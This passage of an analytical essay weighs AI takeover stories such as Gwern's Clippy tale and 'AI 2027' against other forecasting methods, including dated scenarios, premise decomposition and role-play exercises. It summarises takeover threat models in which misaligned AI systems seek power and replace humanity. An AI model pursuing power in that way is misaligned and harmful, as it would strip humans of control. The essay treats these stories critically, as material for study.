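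The exercise did the most harm to the forecasts of experts who were usually the most accurate. Tetlock called these experts foxes because they were self-critical and drew on many ideas, while hedgehogs applied one big theory to everything. Hedgehogs tended to dismiss the strange scenarios. When Tetlock pointed out that the experts' totals were impossible, hedgehogs mostly returned to their original estimates, while foxes moved towards the ones they had formed while imagining the scenarios. Takeover stories describe an enormous change in great detail, often for specialists who pride themselves on being open-minded, so their readers should expect the same effect.

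In a later, more encouraging experiment, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, including Tetlock, randomly assigned people to different kinds of training before a year of forecasting world events (*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, 2014). The scenario training, which took about 45 minutes, taught people to imagine more possibilities and use decision trees. It also warned them against predicting too much change or giving the possible outcomes probabilities that added up to more than 100 per cent. These forecasters were more accurate than those with no training, but less accurate than those trained in probability, who learned, for example, to look at how often similar events had happened before.

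The gains from training were modest. Mellers and colleagues scored accuracy from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst). Among people working alone, forecasts made in the first week of a question scored 0.44 without training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training. In the last week, teams with scenario training did slightly worse than untrained ones. The scenario training also combined imagination with warnings about its dangers, so we can't tell from the experiment which part helped. The questions had checkable answers and stayed open for about three months on average, much less time than most takeover stories cover.

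### Evidence and insight

Wei Dai, a regular writer on LessWrong, answered Yudkowsky's essay by separating evidence from insight. An invented event is not evidence, because nobody observed it, but it can give readers a hypothesis they had never considered and should have taken seriously. A perfect reasoner would gain nothing from this, because it would already know every hypothesis and all its consequences. People can consider only a few possibilities at a time, and they in effect assign zero probability to a hypothesis they have never thought of.

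Nuclear weapons are a good example. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*. The physicist Leo Szilard read it and, as the novelist Max Harms recounts in a 2025 essay, regarded it only as fiction. He remembered it in 1933, when Ernest Rutherford called the idea of harvesting nuclear power hopeless and Szilard set out to prove him wrong. Wells got the details wrong. His bomb burned for days instead of exploding all at once, as Yudkowsky and Nate Soares point out in *Isn’t this AI stuff just science fiction?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book. Szilard took a possibility from the novel but had to get his evidence from physics. However, people remember this case because it turned out well, and nobody keeps a list of the novels that misled scientists.

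One reader of Yudkowsky's work suggested that the forecasters in the Poland experiment who read about an invasion had, in effect, received information. The others may not have thought of Poland, in which case their 0.14 per cent was too low. This may be part of the explanation, but it can't account for the heart attack question, where each student saw both descriptions. And if the invasion was a useful reminder, forecasters should have raised their estimate for a suspension of relations from any cause. Likewise, if a takeover story describes something the reader had overlooked, it can justify a higher estimate for takeover in general, but it can never justify giving the story a higher probability than takeover in general.

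Insight from fiction can also mislead. One commenter on Wei Dai's post felt at first that *Nineteen Eighty-Four* had given them an amazingly useful new perspective, but later decided that it had made them paranoid. Another thought it sad that anyone should have to rely on fiction for such ideas, and argued that in a sane world people would analyse directly what could happen instead of asking what setting would suit an entertaining story. This commenter compared *The Terminator* with the paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI that turns everything into paperclips because that is its only goal. Their opponent agreed about the ideal, but said that most people would never have come across certain ideas about the future if they had waited for serious studies.

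I find the reply strong when applied to Hollywood stories. Direct analysis lets forecasters compare many outcomes and leave the unknown parts blank. But the paperclip maximiser is also an invented machine, and Gwern built a plot around it. Analysts can also write "the AI acquires resources" without noticing that they don't know how, whereas a storyteller has to supply a method.

### Draft, criticise, revise

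The *AI Vignettes Project* (2021), run by the research group AI Impacts, collects short, concrete future histories written for others to criticise. Its main purpose is to check whether abstract views about AI, including theories of extinction and proposals for avoiding it, have any plausible concrete version. AI Impacts also hopes that writers will develop better intuitions and notice recurring themes, and that a varied collection will stop people from fixating on one future.

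The method is to write a draft, ask for comments on its realism, revise it, and repeat until the criticism dies down. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Vignettes workshop*, invited people to do this together online over two days. One of his examples of useful criticism was asking whether the US government would really do nothing at that point. Participants didn't need literary talent or even realistic views to begin with, and they could criticise without writing anything themselves.

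Kokotajlo's comments on another writer's vignette show how the cycle works. He asked for dates, so that readers could build a timeline and judge whether things were happening too quickly. He also questioned a rise in unemployment to early-pandemic levels, because by his rough count the AI systems in the story had replaced at most about a million of more than a hundred million American jobs. The author deleted the unemployment claim and, after another objection from Kokotajlo, raised the cost of training one model from nearly $1 billion to over $10 billion. But the author refused to add dates, because he had no strong view about them and cared more about the order of events. Both positions are reasonable, since dates make a story easier to check but only add invented detail if the author doesn't believe in them.

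A different reader complained that the vignette jumped straight from impressive AI products to the end of the world. The author agreed. He had kept the ending vague because he thought publishing his real theory of the danger might be slightly risky. As a result, the story implied an ending he did not consider very likely, and anyone who took the plot as his forecast would have misunderstood what he believed.

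The conjunction fallacy means that each revision in this cycle can make a vignette more convincing but less probable. Critics often ask why a character would do something, and the easiest fix is to add a reason. Tversky and Kahneman gave students a description of a businessman under police investigation and had them rank several possible findings by probability. When one finding was "killed one of his employees", 23 per cent ranked it above drug addiction. When that finding included a motive, to stop the employee from talking to the police, 50 per cent did, although the motive makes the claim narrower. Deleting a detail, as the author did with unemployment, avoids this problem. AI Impacts also says that it has no systematic way of choosing an unbiased set of scenarios, so the share of its vignettes that end in disaster doesn't indicate how probable disaster is.

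### Persuasion

Harms published his essay on the day his novel *Red Heart*, about China and advanced AI, came out. He argues that fiction changes minds better than most nonfiction. For example, after watching *WarGames*, a 1983 film in which a teenage hacker nearly starts a world war, Ronald Reagan ordered a security review, and the government revised its policies on hacking. Harms admits that some cases like this may be coincidence, and that people who love a certain kind of story may already have leaned towards its ideas.

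Much of Harms's explanation concerns how people read fiction. They will follow a story for hundreds of pages, and they argue less with a character than with an essayist. A novelist can also arrange the world to show whatever they want to discuss, and leave out inconvenient facts. Harms thinks detail convinces people because it usually comes from someone who knows the subject. Trusting detail is sensible when judging a witness, but it can also lead readers to believe details that a novelist made up.

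Harms calls nearly all of these advantages "dual-use", meaning that they help convey falsehoods just as well as truths. The possible exception is that fiction makes readers less defensive. Harms himself once confidently told someone at a party that the Disney corporation did not own Disney World, because he had read it in a science fiction novel years before and remembered it as a surprising fact.

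False ideas about cause and effect may be harder to spot than false facts. *Learning from counterfactuals* argues that a reader's emotional reaction to a story is real evidence, at least about the reader. A commenter replied that readers usually absorb some of the story's logic along with the reaction. If a novelist shows policy X leading to a happy ending, readers may come to like X, even if X would never lead to one. Takeover stories carry the same risk. Because HQU's run is just under the reporting limit, a reader might conclude that a lower limit would prevent a takeover. A lower limit might do so, but the story isn't evidence that it would.

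Harms advises authors to point out what they are unsure of and let readers think about it before the plot gives an answer. Gwern does something like this by leaving open the cause of HQU's sudden improvement. This partly answers Yudkowsky's complaint that an author can't say "I don't know". But HQU still improves, so the story doesn't leave readers uncertain about whether the improvement happens, which matters more than its cause.

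### Yudkowsky's own takeover story

Eighteen years after his warning, Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book written with Soares that contains a takeover story. In *Isn't this AI stuff just science fiction?*, they mostly keep his earlier position. They write that science fiction authors are neither prophets nor "anti-prophets", whose predictions are bound to be wrong, and that it is nearly always better to ignore fiction and examine a technology on its own terms. They suggest that Roosevelt might have dismissed Szilard and Einstein's warning as science fiction if he had first come across the idea of an atomic bomb in Wells's novel.

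They also think that predicting the distant future in detail is close to impossible, but that predicting that intelligent life or machines will transform it is easier. By that distinction, the ending of their takeover story would be a forecast and the events leading up to it an illustration. The book also argues for its conclusion separately, with chapters on how far machines could surpass human thinking and why their goals would differ from ours. A reader who found the plot absurd would still have to answer those arguments. In this respect, the book avoids the 2007 fallacy of using a story in place of an argument.

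Labelling a plot as an illustration does not avoid the psychological problem. Yudkowsky's point about *The Terminator* was that a story affects people's judgement even when they know it is invented. Researchers could measure the effect by giving some readers the book's arguments alone and others the arguments with the story, then comparing their estimates of the probability of takeover. If the second group's estimates were higher, the researchers would still have to find out whether the story had shown those readers a possibility they had missed or had only made a familiar one more vivid.

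## How do takeover stories compare with formal scenario work?

Some forecasters try to stay as concrete as a story while making claims that are easier to test. They write scenarios with specific dates, multiply the probabilities of separate premises, or have people act out a crisis in assigned roles. The table compares these methods with takeover stories on four points.

| Method | How the author chooses the path | Probabilities | Dated claims | Alternatives |
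|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover story | Works towards a takeover | None | Few | None |
| Dated scenario | Picks a likely next step, period by period | For some milestones, in separate documents | Many | A few branches |
| Premise decomposition | Describes no path, only conditions | One for each premise | Usually just a final deadline | Any path that meets the conditions |
| Role-play exercise | Leaves it to the players | Usually none | Few | A new game can go differently |

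### One year at a time

In August 2021, over a year before ChatGPT came out, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, which he had written for a vignettes workshop. He wrote a history of 2022, assumed it had happened, wrote 2023 on that basis, and continued year by year to 2026. He complained that most authors do the reverse, choosing an ending and arranging events to reach it. Working forwards was hard because he had to make up a lot of detail, and he sometimes kept an event he found implausible because he could think of nothing better.

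Takeover stories are closer to the backward method. Clymer's title gives both the ending and the deadline, and Gwern asks readers in his preface to imagine a hard takeoff, so the plot has to contain one. An author who works like this looks for the most believable route to a takeover. The story may be a good account of how a takeover would happen if one did, but it can't help predict whether one will, because the author would have rejected any plot that ended differently.

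Kokotajlo's method leaves the ending open, at least in principle. In his unfinished draft of the year 2027, AI took over, but he found that part so difficult and confusing to write that he published the story without it. The essay's reputation as a forecast therefore comes from its account of the years before the takeover.

Even a careful writer who works forwards can miss the most probable history. Suppose next year has a 60 per cent chance of a boom and a 40 per cent chance of a slump. A boom could lead to any of three equally likely outcomes, while a slump could lead to only one. A writer who always picks the most likely next step will choose the boom and finish with a history that has a 20 per cent chance, even though the history with the slump has a 40 per cent chance.

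### What the 2021 essay got right

*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) checks the claims in Kokotajlo's essay for 2022 to 2024. Of 35 claims, it marks 19 as entirely right, 9 as ambiguous or partly right and 7 as wrong. (Its stated totals for the last two are 8 and 6, but its yearly figures add up to 9 and 7.) The share marked entirely right fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 5 of 10 for 2023 and 7 of 16 for 2024. Kokotajlo seemed to do better on technology than on its wider effects.

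This result is impressive because the wrong claims all went beyond what experts agreed on at the time, but it is also rough. The assessor spent about an hour on it and relied mostly on intuition. A narrative isn't divided into claims, so the assessor had to decide which sentences to count as predictions, and included "The hype is building". An AI model that extracted predictions from the same text found two that the assessor had missed, but it also merged some claims and gave others the wrong year.

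*Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), an interview with Kokotajlo, gives the fullest account for 2025 and 2026. He had expected AI agents that could use a computer and run for long periods by 2025, and he had called 2026 the year of the AI assistant. Both predictions look right. He had also expected companies to train the agents on games such as Diplomacy, but they used problems in mathematics, coding and web research. Chip factories opened much more slowly than he expected.

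Kokotajlo's biggest miss in the essay was predicting that AI propaganda and censorship would become so effective that ideological groups would retreat to separate versions of the internet. He told Collier that he was probably wrong about this, though he thought the effect of AI on opinion was hard to measure. Some of his dates were also off. He predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* points out that this happened in late 2022.

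It is hard to say how much of this success came from writing a story. One reader replied to the essay with a plain list of dated predictions that had taken half an hour to write. The reader correctly predicted that language models would pass the bar exam in 2023, but was much too pessimistic about their mathematical ability. Kokotajlo says he was reasoning about the obvious next step for existing technology and got lucky with the exact years. That reasoning could also produce a list, but writing a story forces the author to check that the predictions fit together.

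### Two endings for *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo used the same method on a larger scale in *AI 2027*, published on 3 April 2025. His co-authors were Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it more engaging. The team describes writing the period up to mid-2025, then the next period, and so on until they reached an ending. They then scrapped it all and started again. They drew on trends in the data, comments from over 100 people, and about 25 tabletop exercises.

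In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain builds a series of AI systems that speed up the development of their successors. In late 2025, Agent-1 is good at helping with research. By September 2027, Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human, and 300,000 copies of it are running. The story then splits into a "race" ending, in which OpenBrain keeps going and the AI systems eventually replace humanity, and a "slowdown" ending, which turns out better.

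AI 2027 has two endings. Its authors wrote the race ending first and say they were not aiming for any particular outcome. They added the second to show a more hopeful future from roughly the same starting point. They knew roughly where that branch had to go, so it was partly written backward from its outcome. Including two endings doesn't mean they thought both were equally likely.

The title of *AI 2027* misled some readers about its forecast. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities), but their median dates were somewhat later. They added a note about this in November 2025. A forecaster who allows for a long delay can give 2027 a higher probability than any other year and still think the event will probably come after it.

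### Measuring the pace

Because the scenario gives dates and numbers, its pace can be compared with that of real events. In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress on measurable quantities at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. At that rate, an event set 21 months after the scenario's publication would happen after about 32 months (21 / 0.65). The rise from fully automated coding to superintelligence, which fills 2027 in the scenario, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which shifted that period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

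The predictions behind that average varied widely in accuracy. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems, would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5 per cent. The authors judged most of their descriptive claims to be on pace. One exception was OpenBrain's lead over its rivals, which the scenario put at three to nine months. The leading American companies were actually within about two months of each other.

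The choice of average also matters. Weighting all 15 predictions equally gives 75 per cent, but seven of them are about computing power, so AI Futures Project averaged by category instead. A published graph of how long a coding task AI can complete also contained a mistake. Progress was at 66 per cent of the pace on that graph, but 104 per cent of the pace that a central run of the authors' model had predicted.

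Still, outsiders can check this kind of work, unlike a story set in "20XX". *AI 2027 Tracker*, an independent project, gives every prediction its own page with evidence for and against.

The forecasters have since revised their timelines considerably. They lengthened them during 2025, but in April 2026 *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The update defines this as the point at which a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

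The largest revision came on 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. A company would choose such a system alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given even odds of such a system arriving before 2029.

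Their main reason was an investigation of Anthropic by METR, the independent evaluator. METR estimated that the company's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the increase. Since 80 per cent of the extra 0.9 is roughly 0.7, AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues put that five months ahead of *AI 2027*. But the estimate is uncertain, and METR removed some of the supporting evidence from the public version, according to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

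The group's formal model had done worse than its story on this point. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive, the model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. This shows that formal models can be badly wrong too, but one success doesn't show that stories forecast better, especially as progress nine months earlier had been slower than the same scenario predicted.

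### Probabilities for the rivals

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, called *AI 2027* a masterful piece of vivid writing but an unconvincing forecast. He objected that it describes one possible future without saying how likely that future is compared with others. *AI 2027* has two endings, but Marcus discusses the darker one and mentions the other only in a footnote. He also thought that *AI 2027* didn't properly explain how anyone could build each new Agent. Agent-2, for example, learns from data that other copies produce. Marcus accepted that this works for mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answers, but he saw no way to make it work for questions such as how a war would turn out.

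To show how unlikely the plot was, Marcus supposed that it needed eight independent conditions, each with a 5 per cent chance. The probability of all eight is 0.05 to the power of eight, or about 4 in 100 billion. This result is so small mainly because of the 5 per cent figure, which he made up for the purpose and considered generous. If each condition had a 50 per cent chance, the result would be 0.4 per cent, and at 80 per cent it would be 17 per cent.

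The conditions are not independent either. A company that has built Agent-3 is much more likely to build Agent-4 than one that hasn't. Marcus also says that if a step comes late, everything after it moves back, so many of the failures he counts would only delay the plot. His calculation is a fair reason to doubt that the whole story will happen on its exact dates, but a poor estimate of the chance of an AI takeover.

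Kokotajlo concedes part of the objection. He told Collier that a complete story is far less likely to be true than a few specific claims, and that scenarios should complement ordinary forecasting, not replace it. He thinks scenarios are useful because writing out each step can make a possibility look more plausible than the author expected, or reveal plot holes the author can't fix. This is a good defence of writing scenarios, but readers still need to get probabilities elsewhere.

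AI 2027 has a supplement that gives probabilities for one important premise, the arrival of superhuman coders. Marcus noted that all the forecasters in the supplement allowed for much later dates, and only one put the chance of 2027 as high as 50 per cent. A team from the forecasting company FutureSearch adapted the supplement's model and concluded that superhuman coders would take longer than AI 2027 predicted, because of research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention. One member of the team found the scenario farfetched at the time but wrote a year later that many of its specific predictions seemed "scarily close" to reality.

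*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025), by a pseudonymous computational physicist, objected especially to the coding model's assumption that AI's progress on longer tasks would keep accelerating. This assumption has a large effect on the forecast. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles at a constant rate, it never reaches infinity. But if the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take a total of 6 / 0.1, or 60 months, so the curve reaches infinity within five years whatever task length it starts from.

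Lifland updated the model in June 2025, but titotal thought most of the objections still stood and worried that people were basing life decisions on it. The forecasters replied that it was the "least bad" model available, and that publishing it let critics see where their estimates came from. They later accepted some of the criticism. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say the method has "huge weaknesses", since people disagree strongly about the shape of the curve and nobody knows what length of task would amount to automated coding. They now also extrapolate from revenue and from how much AI speeds up programmers.

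### Six premises

Premise decomposition assigns a probability to an outcome without telling a story about it. The forecaster lists the conditions for the outcome, estimates the chance of each if all the earlier ones hold, and multiplies the estimates. *Forecasting & Prediction*, a LessWrong guide, illustrates this with Lifland's estimates of the chance that misaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100.

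| Premise | Probability if the earlier ones hold | Probability of all so far |
|---|---|---|
| Someone can build AI that plans and understands its strategic situation | 80% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to use it | 85% | 68% |
| It is difficult to align | 75% | 51% |
| Misaligned systems seek power and cause trillions of dollars in damage | 90% | 46% |
| Humanity permanently loses power | 80% | 37% |
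| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 35% |

The ten-step story in the previous section had a probability of only 11 per cent, although each step was 80 per cent likely. Lifland's total is higher partly because he uses fewer steps and partly because his premises are much broader. His total covers every story that satisfies all six premises, including Gwern's, Clymer's and many that nobody has written.

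The table also makes disagreements easier to find. Someone who agreed with Lifland about everything else but gave only a 25 per cent chance that alignment is difficult would get a total of about 12 per cent. A takeover story has no such number to change. Gwern's HQU is misaligned from the beginning, so a reader can finish the story without asking how often a system like it would turn out well.

However, small differences in the estimates compound. If Lifland had given each premise a probability ten percentage points lower, his total would have been about 16 per cent, less than half his actual figure. *Forecasting & Prediction* says that splitting up a question is believed to improve forecasts because errors in the separate estimates cancel out. Errors cancel out only if they go in different directions, and a forecaster who is too worried or too relaxed about AI in general will probably err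 in the same direction on all six premises. The guide also lists a 2023 post by niplav titled *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak*.

The six premises also leave out the events between them. The fifth is that humanity loses power, with no account of how an AI system would get computers, money, weapons or a power supply. The premises are in logical order, which need not match the order of events. The difficulty of alignment, for instance, is a fact about the technology rather than an event that happens at a particular time.

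Some disasters fall outside the list. People could use an obedient AI to seize power, or humanity could gradually hand over control without trillions of dollars in damage along the way. The first is not a case of misalignment, so Lifland deliberately excludes it from his question. The second might be, and a forecaster who treats 35 per cent as the total risk from misaligned AI would miss it. A strange story could help by showing a path the list doesn't cover.

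### Several scenarios, and several players

Governments faced a similar choice between probabilities and stories before any of these AI scenarios appeared. *The Rise of the Futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson, 2020), a Brookings Institution paper, compares "probabilistic" thinking with "possibilistic" thinking, which focuses on how bad an event would be and leaves its probability open. Officials who rely on probabilities may treat a small one as zero. Before the attacks of September 2001, American agencies received warnings that aircraft could be used as weapons but did not act because they thought the plot highly unlikely.

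Possibilistic thinking can reveal practical weaknesses even when the plot is invented. In Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise about a smallpox attack, officials discovered gaps in hospital capacity and conflicts between state and federal authorities. But scenarios can distort planning. In 1960, about 90 per cent of the nuclear war scenarios at RAND, a research organisation, assumed a surprise attack on the United States, even though such an attack was very unlikely. Planning for it encouraged governments to keep weapons ready for instant launch, which made accidental war more likely.

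Montgomery and Nelson advise governments to commission varied scenarios, since people tend to anchor on a single one. They warn that this may not be enough, because people given several scenarios often fix on a favourite anyway. The AI Futures Project has begun to vary its own scenarios. In January 2026 it published one about several superhuman AI systems competing for control, and it has since released another, *AI 2040: Plan A*. More scenarios do not provide the missing probabilities, though, and Tetlock's experts became less coherent after imagining more futures.

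Another of their rules, that scenarios should change as little as possible about the world, is harder to apply to takeover stories. They give an imminent technological "singularity" as an example of assuming too much. Most of *What 2026 Looks Like* would pass this test, but the later part of *AI 2027* would not. An author can't describe a hard takeoff without a huge break from the past, so the rule would exclude every story about one, good or bad. They also dismiss the paperclip apocalypse as extraordinarily implausible and say it distracts from more likely dangers, such as an AI that deliberately seizes power, as Gwern's Clippy does.

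Avin (2024) compares a wider range of methods in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* and thinks none can reliably predict the future of AI. Fiction is imaginative and open to almost anyone, but authors need to entertain, they tend to give AI a body, and few people hold them responsible for being wrong. Gwern avoids giving AI a body, since Clippy is software spread across a billion devices. Expert studies examine facts and arguments in more depth, but each usually considers the future from the perspective of one discipline, and their predictions have a poor record. Surveys of experts show what the experts believe without explaining why.

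Avin thought there was already too much fiction and wanted more realistic role-plays, in which experts and other participants explore a future together. His survey led to one such game, *Intelligence Rising*. No single author controls the plot of a role-play. Someone playing a government can refuse to start a war, and someone playing a rival company can agree to slow down. The method is therefore well suited to a plot like Clymer's, which depends on many people making bad decisions under pressure. Repeating the game with different players could show whether those decisions are typical or unusually foolish.

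The results still depend heavily on who takes part. Avin warns that gaps in the players' knowledge can slow or derail a game, and that a good game needs skilled organisers. Players also know that nothing real is at stake, and whoever plays the AI has only human intelligence. A group could learn a good deal about how a government might respond to the first week of Gwern's story, but very little about what Clippy2 would do next.
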